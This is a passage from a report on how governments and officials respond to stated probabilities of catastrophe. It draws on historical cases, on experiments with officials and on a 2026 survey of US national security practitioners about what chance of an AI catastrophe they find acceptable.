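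Obama also had to decide how long to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts should say both how likely an event is and how far that estimate might move as more information comes in. They describe two situations in which the current estimate is 70 percent. In the first, analysts have used up every source, and a month later the figure will still be between 60 and 80. In the second, there is an even chance that a month of spying will settle the question either way, so waiting is much more valuable. In an interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman said the clearest briefing would have given Obama a single weighted average and a separate statement of confidence.

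Waiting was also risky. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers*, officials worried that news of the search would leak. Obama later told CNN that bin Laden might have slipped away for years, and that he himself had been confident of getting the troops back (The Washington Times, 2016). He had ordered a full rehearsal in late March. According to Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, the final meeting took place on 28 April, and Obama announced on the night of 1 May that the troops had killed bin Laden. A week later, he was still calling the raid "a 55/45 situation", according to The Washington Times.

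### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had an accurate warning about its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and didn't act on it in time. In 2002 a Japanese government body published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the country's east coast. In 2008 a TEPCO unit used that assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach a maximum of 15.7 metres at the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of up to 15 metres flooded the site, and three reactors melted down.

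The later trials centred on a figure for the height of a wave, not its probability. Managers could tell from it how large a wave to prepare for, but not how urgently. *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, says testimony at the criminal trial showed that executives had delayed and rejected protective measures their own staff had asked for. The government didn't order the company to build defences either.

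TEPCO would have had to pay immediately for defences against a wave that might not come for generations, and it had no outside deadline like the one the egg supply set for the flu vaccine. It seems that no one had decided in advance how reliable a forecast had to be before the company must build. Dutch flood law avoids some of this difficulty because its early trigger lets planning begin while a dyke is still safe enough.

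After the disaster, Japanese courts had to decide whether the 2002 assessment had been good enough to require action. They disagreed.

| Court and year | Case | View of the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 2019 | Criminal charges against executives | Doubtful that the assessment was objectively reliable | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court, 2022 | Residents' claims against the state | The tsunami calculation was reasonable | State not liable |
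| Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Civil suit against executives | The assessment was reliable, so the company had to act | Damages of 13.3 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, 2025 | Criminal charges against executives | Doubts about the assessment's credibility | Acquittals final |
| Tokyo High Court, 2025 | Civil suit against executives | The tsunami was not foreseeable | Damages overturned |

In the criminal case, two former vice presidents faced charges over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation, according to TerraDaily's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). Public prosecutors had dropped the case before a citizens' panel revived it, according to Newsday. Japan Press Weekly (2025), a Communist Party outlet, reported the party's complaint that the final ruling left nobody criminally responsible.

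A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil claim, which explains some of the disagreement, but not why two courts reached opposite results in the same civil suit. The award of 13.3 trillion yen (about $90 billion) is thought to be the largest in Japanese history. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that the higher court found the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, even though the assessment had pointed to one.

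The Supreme Court found the state not liable, although it called the tsunami calculation reasonable, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. The judges thought that defences based on the calculation would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami. A government can therefore escape liability for ignoring a sound warning if the obvious response would have failed.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

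Agencies that track asteroids had already agreed what to do at particular probabilities of impact when a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, a rock 40 to 100 metres across, on 27 December 2024. An impact could have devastated a city, but not a continent. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, put the probability of impact at 1.3 percent in *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025).

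IAWN issued the formal notice because its rules require it to warn the United Nations and the space agencies when the chance of an impact rises above 1 percent. IFLScience's *Global Planetary Defense Protocols Now Active Following Potentially Hazardous Asteroid Discovery* explains that a second group, which advises on space missions, also becomes involved if the object is probably wider than 50 metres and has more than a 1 percent chance of impact within 50 years. In 2025, the estimated chance of impact for another asteroid, about 100 metres across, reached 1 in 8,300, far too low to trigger a notice, before further observations ruled out an impact.

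On 4 February IAWN (2025) decided to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 percent, the agreed level for planning on the ground, or fell below 1 percent. It would also issue one if the chance was still above 1 percent around April, when the asteroid would be moving out of view.

The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 percent in February 2025, according to a United Nations statement reposted by Gondola. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls this the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. The previous such threat, from the much larger asteroid Apophis, reached almost 3 percent in 2004. The probability for 2024 YR4 was below 1 percent by 21 February, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave it as 0.004 percent on 24 February.

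The estimated chance of impact normally rises and then suddenly falls when an asteroid is going to narrowly miss the Earth. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, takes up about 1.3 percent of it. If better measurements shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. One more measurement may then shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance falls to zero. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the estimate was highly responsive to new information, which took only a few weeks of telescope time to get.

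Under the rules, notices had to be issued, the mission advisers were brought in and astronomers kept observing. Planning on the ground would have begun at an impact probability of 10 percent, which the asteroid never reached. The protocol did not commit any government to launch a spacecraft at any stage.

If the probability had still been 2 percent when the asteroid moved out of view, governments would have faced a much harder choice. *2024 YR4* (2026), a study that searched old telescope images for the asteroid, says astronomers could not practically have observed it again until 2028, too late to prepare a mission to deflect it. However, the James Webb Space Telescope made new measurements in February 2026. These ruled out a remaining chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant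 Threat* (2025) called the episode an invaluable chance to test the agency's notification process, though the test did not include deciding whether to pay for a mission.

### Does the probability predict the response?

| Case | Probability, and whose | Time available | Cost of acting | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | 2 to 20%, most expert advisers in private; "unknown", officials | Two weeks to order vaccine | $135 million | National vaccination | No pandemic; programme suspended |
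| One percent doctrine, 2001 | 1%, Cheney's hypothetical figure | Not stated | Not stated | Selective use | Disputed influence on policy |
| Bin Laden raid, 2011 | 30 to 95%, advisers; about 50%, Obama | Months, with a growing risk of leaks | Danger to troops; relations with Pakistan | Raid | Bin Laden killed |
| Fukushima, 2008 to 2011 | Wave of up to 15.7 m, TEPCO unit | Three years, as it turned out | Flood defences at TEPCO's expense | No timely protection | Three meltdowns |
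| 2024 YR4, 2025 | 1.3%, rising to 3.1%, NASA and European Space Agency | Almost eight years to impact; about four months in view | Telescope time; far more for a deflection mission | Notices and observations | Chance fell to 0.004% |

The stated probability predicts governments' responses poorly. The raid was a forceful response to the highest odds, but the asteroid's peak of 3.1 percent was within the range that experts privately gave for a flu pandemic, and governments responded to those two threats very differently. The threats also differed in scale, since a pandemic could have killed far more people than an asteroid of that size.

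Cost explains somewhat more. The flu programme cost about 63 cents per person in the country, and watching an asteroid is cheap, whereas TEPCO faced a large bill for defences it might never need. But Obama ordered the raid even though it was risky in every way and he still had other options.

Officials had a ready plan for both the 1976 vaccination and the 2011 raid, and the raid had been fully rehearsed. TEPCO's staff had also proposed measures, but the company postponed them, so a ready plan isn't enough to make people act. The officials in 1976 and 2011 also believed they would soon lose their chance to act, whereas at Fukushima another year's delay must have seemed safe every year until the last.

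Only the asteroid case had an agreed protocol, and there the protocol was the best predictor of the response, because the agencies did what they had said they would. But its steps cost little, so it was easy to follow. Neustadt and Fineberg's proposed trigger for swine flu would have been harder to follow, because officials would have had to hold back vaccine they already had.

Five cases aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, partly because wanting to act can influence the probability someone states. Sencer wanted a vaccination programme and wrote "strong possibility" where most of his experts had low odds in mind. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that the CIA team leader may have said 95 percent partly to push Obama into acting.

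These cases are also famous because something dramatic happened, so they aren't a fair sample. Suppose governments ignore 100 separate warnings, each with a 5 percent chance of coming true. About five will end in disaster and lead to inquiries, trials and books, while most people will forget the other 95. Anyone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that ignoring a warning usually leads to catastrophe. Conversely, a government that acts on 100 such warnings will seem to have wasted its money about 95 times, even if every decision was sensible. Experiments on officials largely avoid this problem because the researchers choose the probabilities and don't have to wait for a disaster.

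## How do officials respond to probabilities in experiments?

In experiments, officials respond to the probabilities that analysts give them, but they also cling to their earlier beliefs, prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, and are far too certain of their own estimates. Stating probabilities as numbers instead of words made some officials more cautious. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary probabilities, such as 10, 50 or 80 percent, and none shows how likely a catastrophe must be before officials act.

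### Odds in numbers and in words

Intelligence agencies often avoid giving probabilities as numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. One reason for such rules is the fear that a number makes a guess look scientific, so that leaders act on it too readily. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested that fear on 407 officials at two American military colleges. Most were officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

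The officials read fictional proposals and rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported each one and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information. A randomly chosen half saw the odds in words, and the others saw them as percentages. In the middle version of a hostage rescue proposal, analysts thought it "likely", or 65 percent, that the hostages were at a certain compound, and "very likely", or 80 percent, that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there.

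One group of 199 officials read only this story. Average support for the rescue was 5.33 among those who saw words and 4.52 among those who saw numbers. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

The other group, of 208 officials, also judged a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, with odds that ranged from pessimistic to optimistic. Across all the stories, numeric odds lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The middle version of the rescue again showed a large drop, of 0.92 points. So the evidence that numbers make officials less willing to take risks comes mostly from one story, although the effect appeared in both groups. Among 1,458 members of the public, the drop was 0.45 points across all the stories. Numbers did not consistently make people keener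 to act in any version of any story, although the agencies had feared they would.

Friedman and colleagues do not establish why numbers had this effect. Confusion seems unlikely, since people who saw numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions. Numbers may have made it easier to combine the odds. If there is a 65 percent chance that the hostages are there and an 80 percent chance of saving them if they are, the rescue has a 52 percent chance of success, which sounds much less promising than "likely" and "very likely" together.

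The officials also paid attention to how high the odds were. They generally supported proposals with optimistic odds and opposed those with pessimistic ones.

We can't infer from this caution whether a numerical p(doom) would make officials more eager to regulate AI. In the rescue story, the cautious choice is to wait rather than act. With AI, an official might see either restricting a company or leaving it alone as the risky choice.

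### Officials' own estimates

Officials do much worse when they have to estimate the probabilities themselves. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than forty countries and were studying at the defence colleges of Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. They estimated the chance that each of thirty to forty statements was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

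Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The table compares them with members of the public who took one of the same surveys, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament.

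| Stated chance | True among officials | True among the public | True in the Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Someone who gives a true statement a 75 percent chance scores (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06, while someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

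Officials scored better after spending about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. A random group of 689 officials who read this before the survey averaged 0.274 (lower is better), compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not. Nearly all of the gain came from giving less extreme answers. But 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50 percent to every question, and each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

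The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. For 280 questions, Friedman showed some officials one version and others its reverse. For example, some judged the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others judged the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100 percent, but across all the questions they added up to 110 percent. If the same bias affects judgements about AI, officials asked for the chance of catastrophe will sound more pessimistic than those asked for the chance of avoiding one.

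Quick survey answers differ from official assessments. Friedman presents his results as a measure of intuition, and cites a study that found Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. Discussion within an agency might correct a bad first guess, or it might make a like-minded group more extreme. But leaders often have to rely on intuition when time is short, as it was in the 1976 swine flu decision.

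Asking officials for words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. In the larger study, statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. In a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, officials who gave percentages did score 14 percent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they used more extreme values. But the gap shrank to 6 percent with a different method of converting the phrases into numbers, and there was no significant difference among the better-scoring half of participants.

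### How officials revise their beliefs

A government that receives a new risk estimate usually has an opinion already. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) studied this in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, interviewing 217 policymakers, about half of them active negotiators, at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. They asked the policymakers for the probability that global warming by 2100 would fall into each of four ranges, then showed them the main climate models' forecasts for a particular emissions path and asked again.

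About 19 percent of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61 percent moved towards them, and 18 percent did not change their answers. On average, the policymakers' second answers were closer to their first answers than to the forecasts. Business students who had trained for a mock climate negotiation began with similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecasts, and 25 percent of them adopted the forecasts almost exactly.

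Sticking to a first answer can be reasonable for somebody who knows of disputes about the climate models and so gives them less than full weight. But negotiators' answers stayed further from the forecasts than those of the other policymakers at the conference, perhaps because negotiators were reluctant to contradict their country's bargaining position. An official whose ministry has already promised to promote AI could feel similar pressure.

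The format of the forecasts also mattered. Some policymakers saw only the average and a box covering 90 percent of the models' results, while others also saw a dot for each model. Those who saw the dots were more likely to move towards the forecasts, perhaps because they could see how many models agreed. The format had no such effect on the students, so tests on students may not reveal which charts work on officials.

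Many of the policymakers also had trouble with the probabilities. The four ranges covered every possible outcome, so the answers should have added up to 100 percent, but only 18 percent of respondents gave answers that did. Bosetti and colleagues had to rescale the rest. Governments can evidently commit to a goal that their own representatives think they will probably miss. The conference adopted a target of keeping warming well below 2°C, although the policymakers' median estimate of the chance of staying below 2°C was just 8 percent.

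Policymakers may also start out too hopeful. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, ran experiments on aid programmes with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Before seeing any evidence, policymakers expected better results than researchers and aid practitioners did, and were more certain of them, though they said they knew less about the programmes.

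Vivalt and Coville then presented new results, randomly varying both the estimated effect and its margin of error. They tested whether people respond more to good news than to bad, and whether they ignore the margin of error. Vivalt's *Variance neglect* describes the second habit as a failure to take proper account of an estimate's variance. An official with this habit would treat a 10 percent risk the same whether the plausible range was 9 to 11 percent or 1 to 60 percent.

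Elected politicians, who often make the final decision, are no less prone to bias. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer et al., 2018) reports decision experiments with sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more likely than ordinary citizens to persist with a failing policy because they had already spent money on it, and to prefer whichever option was described as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on wording. Many people choose differently when told that a plan will save 200 of 600 lives than when told that 400 people will die, although the outcomes are identical. A politician might likewise react differently to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

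### Unknown and disputed odds

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, measured it in 80 people from 49 countries at the Paris conference. Just over half were negotiators, and most of the others represented campaign groups or worked in research. Each participant bet on red or black, then chose the urn from which the researchers would draw a ball. A correct bet was worth €50, but only one participant in fifty would play for real money.

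The first urn held 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The researchers compared it with three others:

| Alternative urn | Preferred the 50/50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls, colours unknown | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| One expert says all red, another says all black | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| A coin toss makes it all red or all black | 30% | 51% | 19% |

A person with no reason to favour either colour has an even chance of winning with any of the urns. But more than half of the policymakers avoided the urn with unknown colours, and about half avoided the one on which the experts disagreed. Far fewer avoided the coin toss, where the odds were known but took a little thought to work out. Berger and Bosetti conclude that many of the policymakers treat an unknown probability as fundamentally different from a known one, and that their choices weren't simply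 due to bad arithmetic. Students were even more averse, with 70 percent avoiding the urn with unknown colours.

Of these experiments, the urn with two experts comes closest to the dispute over p(doom), in which some experts put the chance of catastrophe near zero and others near certainty. But the participants could always choose a bet with known odds, and a government deciding about AI can't. It can't be sure what will happen if it allows a powerful system or what it will lose by forbidding one. An official who dislikes unknown odds could therefore treat them as a reason to stop the technology or to leave it alone. In 1976, an "unknown" probability of a flu pandemic helped persuade the US health secretary to act.

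A preference between urns may not carry over to decisions people make together, either. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 members of the Spanish public play a game in which a group succeeded only if its members contributed enough in total. One theory of ambiguity aversion predicted that people would give more if they didn't know the odds. On average, hiding the odds made no difference.

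Officials might handle disputed estimates better if analysts stated their confidence separately from the probability. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) returns to this distinction from the study of the bin Laden raid.

### How the public divides money between catastrophes

None of these experiments asked officials to choose between threats to human survival. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reports experiments on this choice with 2,072 members of the American public. In the first, each of the 783 participants included in the analysis divided an imaginary $100 million between efforts to prevent three independent disasters, any one of which would end humanity. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce its probability.

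Because humanity has to survive all three, the aim is to maximise the product of the three chances of survival:

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the chance of surviving a danger if nobody spends anything on it, v is the money spent on it, and a is the improvement each dollar buys. The best plan favours dangers for which s is low compared with a.

Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 percent gives a 3.6 percent chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the second to 80 percent gives only 3.2 percent (4% × 80%). The 5-point increase helps more because it more than doubles the first chance, while the 40-point increase only doubles the second.

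Participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the participants' choices and estimated that they gave the effectiveness of spending about 80 percent of the weight it should have had, and the chance of survival only about a quarter. The mistake persisted when the researchers reworded the task to emphasise survival.

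The mistake matters most when catastrophe is very likely. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4 and 40 percent, adding one percentage point to the first raises the chance of surviving both by 25 percent, while adding it to the second raises it by 2.5 percent. If the chances are 90 and 99 percent, the gains are 1.1 and 1.0 percent, so it hardly matters which danger gets the money if it buys the same improvement in both. A government that put AI risk at 90 percent could therefore waste a lot of its budget by dividing it evenly. One that put AI risk at 10 percent, and its other extinction risks lower, could fund whatever reduced risk most cheaply and do nearly as well as with the best allocation.

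Elga and colleagues did not test officials. Officials may well make the same mistake as the participants in that study, because officials and the public gave similar answers in Friedman's studies. However, policymakers and students did differ in the Paris experiments.

### What a conjoint experiment could add

Real decisions about dangerous technology involve benefits, costs and doubts about the experts, as well as the probability of catastrophe. A conjoint experiment measures how much each one affects people's choices. Respondents choose between two proposals shown side by side, then repeat the task with new pairs. A computer sets every feature of every proposal at random.

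Suppose 200 officials each make eight choices between two plans for an advanced AI system. Every plan states a chance of catastrophe, an economic benefit and the source of the risk estimate. The officials would consider 3,200 plans in total, about a third of them at each of three levels of risk, and the results might look like this:

| Chance of catastrophe in the plan | Share of such plans chosen |
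|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 65% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 10% | 30% |

Raising the risk from 1 to 10 percent lowers a plan's success rate by 25 percentage points. The computer set each plan's features independently, so riskier and safer plans had the same benefits and sources on average. The difference must therefore be due to the probability, apart from random variation.

The researchers could also calculate how much extra economic benefit would make up for a higher risk, or test whether officials respond less to a figure from a campaign group than to one from a government laboratory. Because each official judges many plans, the researchers can answer several such questions with a fairly small sample, which is useful when officials are busy and hard to recruit.

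But these results would not reveal a threshold. An official who finds both plans intolerable still has to choose one, so the 55 percent in the table doesn't mean that 55 percent of officials would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Researchers would have to ask separately whether each plan should go ahead at all. The average also wouldn't show whether officials are divided. A drop of 25 points might mean that the higher risk puts every official off somewhat, or that a minority will never accept it and the rest don't care.

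Researchers do not appear to have published a conjoint experiment that presents officials with different probabilities of catastrophe. Political scientists have run conjoint experiments with other political elites, for example by asking local party leaders in the United States which kinds of candidate could win an election. These studies show that busy political figures will answer conjoint surveys, but they do not measure how those figures weigh a risk of mass death.

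The hostage experiment by Friedman and colleagues is closer in subject because it randomly varied the odds that officials saw. The chance that the hostages were at the compound was 50, 65 or 80 percent in the pessimistic, middle and optimistic versions. But officials judged one plan at a time, and the odds varied only as part of these set versions, not independently. The experiment shows that officials care about odds in that range, but not how much benefit would make up for a given increase in risk. In a 2026 survey, national security practitioners answered more direct questions about acceptable risks from AI.

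### Very small probabilities

The seven phrases in the study by Friedman and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal parts. The lowest, "remote", covers everything up to about 14 percent, so an official who thinks in these terms might see no difference between a p(doom) of 10 percent and the 1 in 10,000 a year that Britain's HSE sets as its limit for the public.

It is also very hard to test whether anyone judges tiny probabilities well. If officials had answered "1 in 10,000" to all 63,130 questions in Friedman's study, and that had been the correct probability, only about six of the statements would have been true. If the correct probability had been 1 in 100,000, the expected number would have been less than one. Telling good judges from bad ones would take far more questions than any official could answer.

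For the same reason, nobody should simply extrapolate Friedman's results to rare disasters. He advises officials who consider something unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40 percent than to 10. That is sensible for the kind of statement in his surveys, many of which turned out to be true, but it would be absurd for a reactor accident that engineers expect once in 100,000 years, because their estimate rests on an analysis of how components fail. His finding about certainty probably does apply in the common case where an official calls a catastrophe impossible without any such analysis, so that assurance deserves very little trust.

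Researchers have tested probabilities closer to published AI risk estimates of 5, 10 or 20 percent than to regulators' limits. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how an official would react to a p(doom) figure than to how they would judge a risk of one in a million. However, the analysts in the hostage stories gave a single agreed figure for each risk, while an official who asks about AI will hear many different figures.

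## What chance of an AI catastrophe do national security officials say is acceptable?

American national security practitioners don't agree on how large a chance of an AI catastrophe is acceptable. In what seems to be the only published survey to ask them, 35 percent set their limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to set one. The survey's best-known finding is that a majority think the risk has already reached their own limit. That majority is 34 of 56 people, and nine of the 34 may think the risk is below their limit. Nobody appears to have asked officials which measures they would support at a given probability.

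### The survey and its respondents

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere inspired the project. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit behind a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

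IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 111 people who completed the survey, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and National Security Council staff, along with some academics and private-sector experts. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said her organisation had previously found this group very difficult to reach.

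People who already worry about AI were probably more likely to take part, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which is surely not true of national security officials in general. The results therefore describe the officials most involved with AI, who may also have the most influence over it.

IST collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before the public learned of that summer's main AI security incidents. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

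### How likely the respondents think a catastrophe is

The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. About 26 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 40 percent put it at 5 percent or more, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey. A majority thought AI had less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within fifty years.

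Respondents gave far higher figures for a loss of control. Their median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The press release misstates this result as 33 percent of respondents expecting a loss of control. In the launch interview, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 33 percent.

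This group's p(doom) could therefore be 33 percent or less than 1 percent, depending on whether "doom" includes people losing control of AI and surviving. Most respondents apparently think that people could lose control without a mass killing, or that the loss would be limited or temporary. Or they may not have checked their answers against one another. When asked when advanced AI would arrive, 17 of the 111 gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent chance by 2035 but a 50 percent chance by 2030.

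### The limits they set

IST then asked how high a chance of catastrophe society should tolerate in order to lead the world in AI, given the economic and strategic gains leadership might bring. Respondents chose from a list of ranges.

| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% | About 15% (the remainder) |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% |
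| 20% or higher | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

The most popular range, which is also the lowest, is the least informative because it includes both Compton's supposed limit of three in a million and a limit of 0.9 percent, which is 3,000 times higher. If the limit covers the period to 2050, a 1 percent chance spread evenly over those years is about 1 in 2,400 a year, or about twice the frequency that Britain's HSE considers tolerable for an industrial accident that kills 50 people. Some respondents in this range may want AI to be as safe as a nuclear power station, while others would accept a risk far above anything a safety regulator allows, and the survey results don't distinguish between them.

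At the other end, about one respondent in eight would accept a chance of 20 percent or more that AI kills at least 10 million people, which is far above any regulator's limit. These respondents may believe that losing the lead in AI to China would be more dangerous, but the published results don't include their reasons.

None of these limits is for extinction. Ten million deaths would be about one in 800 people alive today, so someone who accepts a 5 percent chance of that might accept only a much smaller chance of everyone dying.

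### The 61 percent headline

To find out whether respondents thought the risk was already too high, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate with the same person's limit. Only 56 people had given concrete answers to both questions. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of people:

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
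|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No comparison possible | 55 | | 50% |

IST combined the experts who put the risk above their limit with those who put it at their limit, and reported the total as 61 percent. It also wrote in a chart title that most experts put the risk above their limit, but only 45 percent did. Just three more people thought the risk was too high than thought it was low enough.

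Each of the nine people in the middle row could think the risk is either above or within their limit. Suppose two respondents choose "1 to under 5 percent" for both questions. One thinks the risk is 4 percent and would accept 2, while the other thinks it is 2 percent and would accept 4. Only the first thinks AI is too dangerous, but their survey answers are identical. If all nine were like the second respondent, 31 of the 56 would think the risk was within their limit, and the majority would switch sides.

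The lowest range makes this problem worse because it covers every answer below 1 percent. A respondent who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, but would accept one in a thousand, falls in that range on both questions. IST counts that person among those who put the risk "at or above" their limit, although the limit is a thousand times higher than the estimate.

IST's way of counting the nine is defensible, because its researchers describe the question in two ways. In the text, the chosen range contains the most risk that society should accept, but in a chart caption it is the range in which pursuing AI leadership would become unacceptable. If respondents understood the question the second way, anyone whose estimate fell in the range they chose thought the risk was already unacceptable.

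The comparison leaves out 55 of the 111 respondents. About half of those 55 were too uncertain to set a limit, and the others presumably skipped a question or were unsure of the risk. Officials who can't put a number on a catastrophe may be more or less worried than the rest, so the 56 who were included may not represent the whole group. Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 61 percent figure would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half.

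The comparison does show that at least 25 people with experience close to government think the chance of AI killing 10 million people is higher than society should tolerate, and that they told researchers so in confidence.

### Accepting a risk for the sake of AI leadership

HSE's tolerability limit applies whatever ordinary benefits an activity brings, but IST asked how much risk respondents would accept in exchange for a particular benefit. The answers therefore depend on how much respondents value that benefit, as well as how much they fear a catastrophe. If two respondents are equally afraid of a catastrophe, one who sees little value in American leadership could set a much lower limit than one who fears Chinese dominance.

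The two questions also cover different dangers. The estimate includes catastrophes from anyone's AI, and 72 percent of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to national security. The limit is the risk the United States should accept to stay ahead. An official might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the country keeps racing and 12 percent if it stops and a less careful rival takes the lead. That official could set a limit of 5 percent, consider the present risk unacceptable, and still favor racing.

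AI companies face a similar problem when they judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as what is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow undetected. Each company could truthfully report that its new model added almost nothing to the risk from its competitors' models.

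### Asking officials what they would do

IST didn't ask what the government should do if the risk exceeded respondents' limits, but respondents' answers to other questions suggest that many would not want drastic action. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent preferred a balance, 29 percent leaned towards speed and 32 percent leaned towards safety, including only 12 percent who wanted to prioritise safety strongly. IST hasn't published how the people who put the risk above their limit answered this question, so that 12 percent may well come from this group.

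Respondents agreed much more on specific prohibitions. About 96 percent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 percent would forbid AI from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. About 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. None of these questions included a probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off-limits "regardless of the odds" than to agree on an acceptable risk.

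That may be right, but the nuclear question is easy to agree on. Few people in Washington want to hand launch decisions to a machine, so a ban would require them to give up almost nothing. Halting the development of a commercially valuable model would mean giving up far more, and officials might want to know the odds of catastrophe before doing that.

A poll proposed on LessWrong in 2025 would ask US national security officials which measures they would support at each of several probabilities of human extinction. Its proposer strongly suspected that the government would send in the FBI if it really believed AI companies had a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. Other commenters offered to help find funding, and one pointed out that former officials would be easier to recruit but might not think like current ones. No one appears to have published such a poll as of December 2026. IST's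 survey is the nearest equivalent, and it shows that enough officials will answer questions of this kind.

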